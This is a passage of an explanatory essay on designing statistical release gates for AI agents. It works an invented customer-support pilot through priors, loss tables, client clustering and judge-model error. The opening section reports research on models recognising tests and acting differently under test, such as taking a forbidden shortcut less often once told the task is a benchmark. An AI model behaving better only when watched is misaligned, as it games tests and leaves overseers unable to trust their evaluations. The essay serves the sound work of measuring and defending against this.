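
Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

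Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

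*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

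*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports another experiment, with a large effect in the other direction. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

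If a company's tests contained a similar clue and real tasks did not, a gate with a 10% limit would almost certainly pass a model that took the shortcut in 34% of real tasks. The chance of passing would be about 96% with 200 test runs and practically 100% with 2,000.

This break is hard to correct with a prior because the direction of its effect varies. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not say whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. A company could build a prior by comparing behavior in tests and in real use for several past models, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. But the two Anthropic models show that this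 gap can change greatly between versions.

This problem affects conversations with pilot users less than artificial tests, because the conversations are real use. A gate that relies on both should report them separately, so that a large number of test results does not outweigh a smaller number of conversations.

### Five gates in a row

A clinical team usually makes one decision between its pilot and the main trial, which then measures directly whether the treatment works. An AI rollout may have five gates. Suppose each gate passes an unfit system 20% of the time. If the gates' errors are independent, an unfit system passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five gates miss the same unfit systems, that probability is 20%.

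Even a partial overlap in the faults that gates miss removes most of the benefit of using several gates. Suppose 10% of unfit systems have a fault that none of five gates can detect, and each of the rest has an independent 11% chance of passing each gate. Each gate still passes about 20% of unfit systems, but about 10% pass all five, roughly 300 times as many as if the gates' errors were independent.

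False stops also add up. If each gate independently stops 10% of fit systems, only 59% (0.9⁵) pass all five. To let 90% through, the company would have to keep the false-stop rate at each gate to about 2%. If every gate misses the same unfit systems, a series of gates can do worse than one. If half of all systems are unfit, 82% of those that pass a single gate are fit, compared with 75% of those that pass all five, because the later gates stop more fit systems but no more unfit ones.

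The overlap between the gates' errors is a nuisance parameter, like the correlation between tests in a single gate. A company can put a prior on either, but can't narrow that prior without knowing which systems were unfit. A fault that the gates all miss because nobody has thought of it is a break.

To learn about the overlap, a company could take versions with planted faults, like those for checking its reviewers, and run them through the tests used at all five gates without exposing real users. If none of 59 independently produced versions passed every gate, the company could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such versions would pass. To support the 0.03% figure directly, it would need about 9,400 versions, again with none passing every gate.

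## A gate for an AI agent pilot, calculated from start to finish

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company is piloting a customer support agent with a few business clients and must decide whether to open it to many more. The agent can issue refunds and change account details, so the main worry is serious errors, such as a refund sent to the wrong person. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe real support agents at the bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* and warn that a single mistaken action can be very costly.

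To keep the arithmetic short, the agent's true error rate can take only three values:

| True state | Serious errors | Prior probability | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 in 200 conversations | 0.3 | Stop |
| Amber | 1 in 500 conversations | 0.4 | Fix, then proceed |
| Green | 1 in 2,000 conversations | 0.3 | Proceed at once |

The company gives a false go a weight of 0.6, a false stop 0.3 and needless rework 0.1. With the general loss table that Wilson and colleagues give for three verdicts, the expected losses are:

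- Red: 0.3 × (*p*A + *p*G)
- Amber: 0.7 × *p*R + 0.1 × *p*G
- Green: 0.6 × *p*R + 0.9 × *p*A

If the conversations are independent, the number of serious errors follows the Poisson formula, where *m* is the expected number:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

### A thousand conversations

In 1,000 conversations, the company should expect 5 errors from a red system, 2 from an amber one and 0.5 from a green one. This pilot is too small for a green verdict. Even if there are no errors, the system has a 23% chance of being amber, and proceeding at once has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for fixing the system first. The verdict is therefore amber for zero to two errors and red for three or more. A green verdict would require at least 1,657 conversations without an error.

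A sample of 1,000 can be large enough if the limit is looser. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Airbnb required its support assistant to keep bad responses to 1% or less and to be correct at least 90% of the time, among other conditions. Airbnb measured correctness on about 1,000 conversation turns. If it measured bad responses on 1,000 independent turns and graded them all correctly, an assistant with a true bad-response rate of 2% would pass the 1% limit about 1% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% about 99% of the time. The paper does not report such error rates, and says its quality scores are not powered significance tests.

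### Three thousand conversations

With 3,000 conversations, the expected numbers of errors are 15, 6 and 1.5. Suppose the pilot finds exactly one:

| True state | Chance of exactly one error | Multiplied by the prior | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.001% |
| Amber | 0.0149 | 0.0059 | 5.6% |
| Green | 0.3347 | 0.1004 | 94.4% |

Dividing each entry in the third column by the column's total gives the posterior probabilities. The expected losses are then 0.30 for a red verdict, 0.09 for amber and 0.05 for green, so the company should proceed. With two errors, the system is still 81% likely to be green, but the verdict changes to amber. Proceeding would have an expected loss of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for fixing the system first, because the company considers releasing an amber system nine times as bad as fixing a green one.

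Repeating the calculation for every possible count gives the full rule: green for zero or one error, amber for two to nine, and red for ten or more. Adding up the Poisson probabilities in each range shows how often a system in each state gets each verdict:

| True state | Green verdict | Amber verdict | Red verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 55.8% | 44.2% | Under 0.01% |
| Amber | 1.7% | 89.9% | 8.4% |
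| Red | Under 0.01% | 7.0% | 93.0% |

The company can now calculate the three error probabilities by multiplying these figures by the prior. Terms too small to affect the result are left out:

- False go: 0.3 × 0.070 (red system, amber verdict) + 0.4 × 0.017 (amber system, green verdict) = 0.028
- False stop: 0.4 × 0.084 (amber system, red verdict) + 0.4 × 0.017 (amber system, green verdict) = 0.041
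- Needless rework: 0.3 × 0.070 (red system, amber verdict) + 0.3 × 0.442 (green system, amber verdict) = 0.154

Needless rework is by far the most common mistake, because the company gave it the smallest weight. The pilot is still well worth running. Without one, the company's best option is to stop, which has an expected loss of 0.21. A pilot of 1,000 conversations reduces this to 0.096, and one of 3,000 reduces it to 0.044.

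A system with one error in 1,000 conversations falls between amber and green. It would get a green verdict 20% of the time and an amber verdict 80% of the time. As in the adherence example, neither verdict counts as an error.

### When client organisations differ

The calculation so far assumes that every conversation has the same chance of an error. In practice, some organisations have more complicated products or worse documentation than others, which can raise their error rates. Suppose these rates follow a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5 and a mean equal to the system's average error rate. Half the organisations then have error rates below 45% of the average, and about one in twelve has a rate more than three times the average.

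If each organisation supplies the same number of conversations, the total number of errors follows a negative binomial distribution. With *s* equal to half the number of organisations, the chances of zero errors and one error are:

P(0) = [*s* / (*s* + *m*)]^*s*

P(1) = *s* × [*m* / (*s* + *m*)] × P(0)

For an amber system and 20 organisations, *s* is 10 and *m* is 6, so the two probabilities are 0.009 and 0.034. The chance of a green verdict is therefore 4.3% instead of 1.7%. The other errors also become more common if the company keeps its rule:

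| Source of the 3,000 conversations | Amber system gets green | Red system avoids red | False go | False stop | Needless rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.7% | 7% | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.154 |
| 20 organisations | 4.3% | 19% | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.185 |
| 4 organisations | 15.6% | 38% | 0.176 | 0.142 | 0.219 |

With only four organisations in the pilot, most can easily be clients for whom the agent happens to work well. A company that assumed independence would publish a false-go probability of 0.028 when the true figure was more than six times as high.

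Knowing how much organisations differ helps only a little. With 20 organisations, the best rule becomes green for no errors, amber for one to eight, and red for nine or more. This lowers the false-go probability from 0.073 to 0.044 but raises the other two error probabilities, so the expected loss falls only from 0.083 to 0.078. With four organisations, no result from 3,000 conversations gives a green verdict. The company would need about 17,400 error-free conversations, more than ten times as many as if conversations were independent, so its time would be better spent recruiting more organisations.

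The company can't reliably estimate the shape parameter from the pilot, because an amber system produces only about six errors in total. It would have to use logs from earlier products or publish the gate's error rates for several values of the parameter.

### When the judge model makes mistakes

Few companies would pay people to read all 3,000 conversations, so suppose a judge model reads them instead. It catches 70% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the conversations without one. That sounds accurate, but nearly all the conversations are free of serious errors:

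| True state | Serious errors expected | Errors the judge flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1.5 | 1.05 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Amber | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Red | 15 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 13.5 |

About three-quarters of the flags on a green system are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about as many false flags as real ones.

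If the company treats each of the judge's flags as an error, a green system's chance of a green verdict falls from 56% to 9%. A red system's chance of avoiding a red verdict also rises, from 7% to 14%, because the judge's missed errors outnumber its false flags on such a system.

Allowing for the judge's error rates when calculating the posterior doesn't help here, because the best rule based on flags has exactly the same cut-offs. The false flags make green and amber systems harder to tell apart, and no threshold can recover the lost information.

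A better solution is to have people check every flagged conversation. There will usually be fewer than 20, and if the reviewers are right, their checks will remove the false flags. The best rule is then green for no confirmed errors, amber for one to six, and red for seven or more. Under this rule, a green system gets a green verdict 35% of the time, and an amber system gets a green verdict 1.5% of the time. A red system gets a green or amber verdict 10% of the time.

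Checking the flags also means the company doesn't need to know the judge's false-flag rate, which is difficult to measure when it is this low. An estimate from 500 conversations that people had labelled as error-free would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.105-point difference between the flag rates of green and amber systems. Fiedler warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the labelled sample is small.

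Tightening the pass threshold, as Feng and colleagues do, would not help here. Suppose the company wants to show, at the 5% significance level, that its system's error rate is below one in 500. With those 500 labelled conversations, 50 labelled errors and 3,000 judged conversations, their formula gives a threshold below zero flags, so no system could pass.

Checking flags does not reveal the errors the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, and its title refers to the share of defects a judge caught. If the invented company's judge caught 20% of errors instead of 70%, and the company kept the rule it had chosen for a 70% catch rate, a red system would avoid a red verdict 97% of the time.

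The company can estimate the judge's catch rate by giving it conversations with known serious errors, preferably real ones rather than planted ones. A hundred independent examples would be enough to estimate a rate of 70% to within about 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another way to combine a few human labels with many from a judge, but the method still needs labelled failures, which are scarce when errors are this rare.

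### A second endpoint that should be easy to measure

An agent could avoid almost every serious error by passing difficult cases to people. The company therefore also measures the resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the agent solves the customer's problem without human help. It considers 60% poor and 70% good, and sets the threshold at 65%.

This threshold is realistic. Fin, which sells a support agent, promises to pay certain large customers $1 million if the agent resolves less than 65% of their conversations. To qualify, a customer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month.

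With 3,000 independent conversations, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Both the poor and the good system are more than five standard errors from the threshold, so the chance of a wrong verdict is negligible. Now suppose that resolution rates vary between organisations with a standard deviation of 10 points. If *K* organisations supply equal numbers of conversations, the variance of the overall rate is approximately:

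0.10² / *K* + 0.23 / 3,000

More conversations from the same clients reduce only the second term. With four organisations, the standard error is 5.1 points and the chance of a wrong verdict is about 16%. With 20, these fall to 2.4 points and about 2%.

A spread of 10 points is not extreme. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* gives typical ranges of 35% to 55% in healthcare and 60% to 84% in online retail. A pilot with four retailers would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would perform for hospitals. Fin also gives a typical range of 20% to 45% for the first two months of deployment and 60% to 75% after six months to a year. A gate that applied the 65% threshold after six weeks could stop an agent that would have passed later.

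The definition of "resolved" matters even more. According to Fin, differences between vendors' definitions can change the reported rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, two to three times the gap between the company's poor and good systems. Some vendors count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying. These are a vendor's figures, but they show why the company has to settle on a definition before the pilot.

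A higher automation rate does not guarantee happier customers either. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a test of a new support agent with about 17,700 conversations in each group. The new agent raised the share of conversations handled automatically from 63.3% to 80.8%, but average customer satisfaction was slightly lower (4.38 compared with 4.45). The researchers randomised and resampled by customer, which accounts for repeat conversations with the same person. However, a test at one company cannot show how much results vary between companies.

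The two endpoints also affect each other. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise customer satisfaction by sending hard cases straight to people, but this lowers the self-service rate. The invented company could reduce serious errors the same way. If engineers make the agent more cautious after an amber verdict, the company has to measure the resolution rate again, because the fix may have pushed it below 65%.

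### Losses that grow with the next stage

Constant losses ignore how many people will use the system next. After one error in 3,000 conversations, the verdict is green whether the next stage has 10,000 conversations or a million. The expected error rate is the average of the three possible rates, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

0.944 × 1/2,000 + 0.056 × 1/500 + 0.00001 × 1/200 = 0.000584

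The company should therefore expect about 6 serious errors in the next 10,000 conversations and 584 in the next million. Most of these would occur even if the system were certainly green, because a green system makes 500 per million.

A simple alternative for an AI gate is to count errors. Suppose a fix costs as much as 20 serious errors, turns an amber system into a green one, and does nothing for a system in any other state. In a next stage of *N* conversations, the expected number of errors it prevents is:

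*N* × *p*A × (1/500 − 1/2,000)

The fix is worthwhile if this is more than 20:

| Errors in the pilot | Verdict with constant losses | Expected errors in the next million conversations | Fix first if the next stage is larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 522 | 910,000 conversations |
| 1 | Green | 584 | 240,000 conversations |
| 2 | Amber | 788 | 70,000 conversations |
| 5 | Amber | 1,933 | 14,000 conversations |

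With constant losses, the gate always requires a fix after two errors. When losses grow with exposure, the company can reasonably move to 50,000 conversations after two errors and keep measuring, but a single error is enough to justify a fix before a stage of a million conversations.

Benefits and expected losses both grow with the size of the next stage, so its size does not determine whether releasing the system is worthwhile. After one error in the pilot, the company should expect one serious error in every 1,712 conversations. Release is worthwhile only if the average serious error costs less than the benefit of that many conversations. In one of Fin's examples, a conversation handled by a person costs $8 and a resolution by the agent costs $0.99. At a resolution rate of 70%, the agent saves about $4.90 per conversation, or $8,400 for every serious error. That might easily cover a mistaken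 refund, but not a mistake that empties a customer's account.

A company that does not want savings to outweigh harm in this way can instead limit the expected number of errors in each stage. With one error in the pilot, a limit of ten would allow about 17,000 conversations in the next stage. Further clean results could raise this only to 20,000, because the prior gives no probability to anything better than a green system. To run a larger stage, the company would have to improve the agent or accept more errors.

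### Changing the prior

The prior of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 is a judgement, so the company should check how much the results depend on it. The table below shows the results for 3,000 independent conversations under pessimistic, original and optimistic priors. In the last column, the simulated truth is drawn from the same prior that the analysis uses.

| Prior: red, amber, green | Errors allowed for green | Red from | Amber system gets green | Green system gets green | False go |
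|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 9 errors | 0.2% | 22% | 0.020 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 or 1 | 10 errors | 1.7% | 56% | 0.028 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0 to 2 | 10 errors | 6.2% | 81% | 0.019 |

The threshold for a green verdict changes, while the threshold for stopping stays almost the same. The pessimistic and optimistic companies would publish nearly equal false-go probabilities (0.020 and 0.019), although the optimistic company's rule gives an amber system a green verdict 25 times as often as the pessimistic company's rule. As with TIGA-CUB, readers could see this difference only if the companies also published the error rates for each true state.

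With the pessimistic prior, 1,000 conversations are still too few for a green verdict, but with the optimistic prior they are enough if there are no errors. Under all three priors, each rule gives an amber system a green verdict at least four times as often when the conversations are clustered in four organisations as when they are independent.

The estimate of 584 errors in the next million conversations is also fairly stable. It becomes 727 under the pessimistic prior, 519 under the optimistic one, and 667 under a flat prior over all possible rates. The estimate for a pilot with no errors is less stable, since a flat prior reduces it from 522 to 333. The three-state prior rules out any rate below 1 in 2,000, so no pilot result can bring the estimate below 500.

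### What a published gate should state

Clinical teams often leave out basic information about how they chose their criteria. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* found that 148 of 160 publications did not report who had decided on them. Wilson and colleagues cite recommendations that teams fix progression criteria in the protocol, in agreement with the funder. A company usually has no outside funder to agree with, so publishing the gate before the pilot begins is the closest equivalent. It should include:

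- the exact configuration under test, including the model, instructions and tools, and the size and expected users of the next stage
- a definition of each endpoint, with examples of serious errors and the time allowed for a problem to reappear before a conversation counts as resolved
- the true rates that count as red, amber and green, and the verdict for every possible result, including missing data
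- the losses, who chose them, and whether they grow with the number of users
- the analysis prior, and the prior probability that the system is unfit
- the number of organisations, the largest share of conversations that any one may supply, and the assumed variation between them
- the judge model's version, instructions and threshold, how often it misses errors and raises false flags, and who checks its flags
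- the probability of each verdict for several fixed error rates, including some close to the thresholds, under favourable and unfavourable assumptions about clustering and the judge
- the fix planned after an amber verdict, the number of attempts allowed, and who may override the rule and in which direction
- the simulation code, so that others can repeat the calculation with different assumptions

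The consulting firm that uses the AGO gate already does some of this routinely. Zeloni and colleagues record the prior and thresholds with every run, and the report shows how the gate weights the categories of questions. They also tie each validation of a judge to one model version, set of instructions and threshold, so the firm has to validate the judge again after any change to it. The invented company would need the same rule, because an updated judge that caught fewer errors would make the agent look safer even if the agent hadn't changed.
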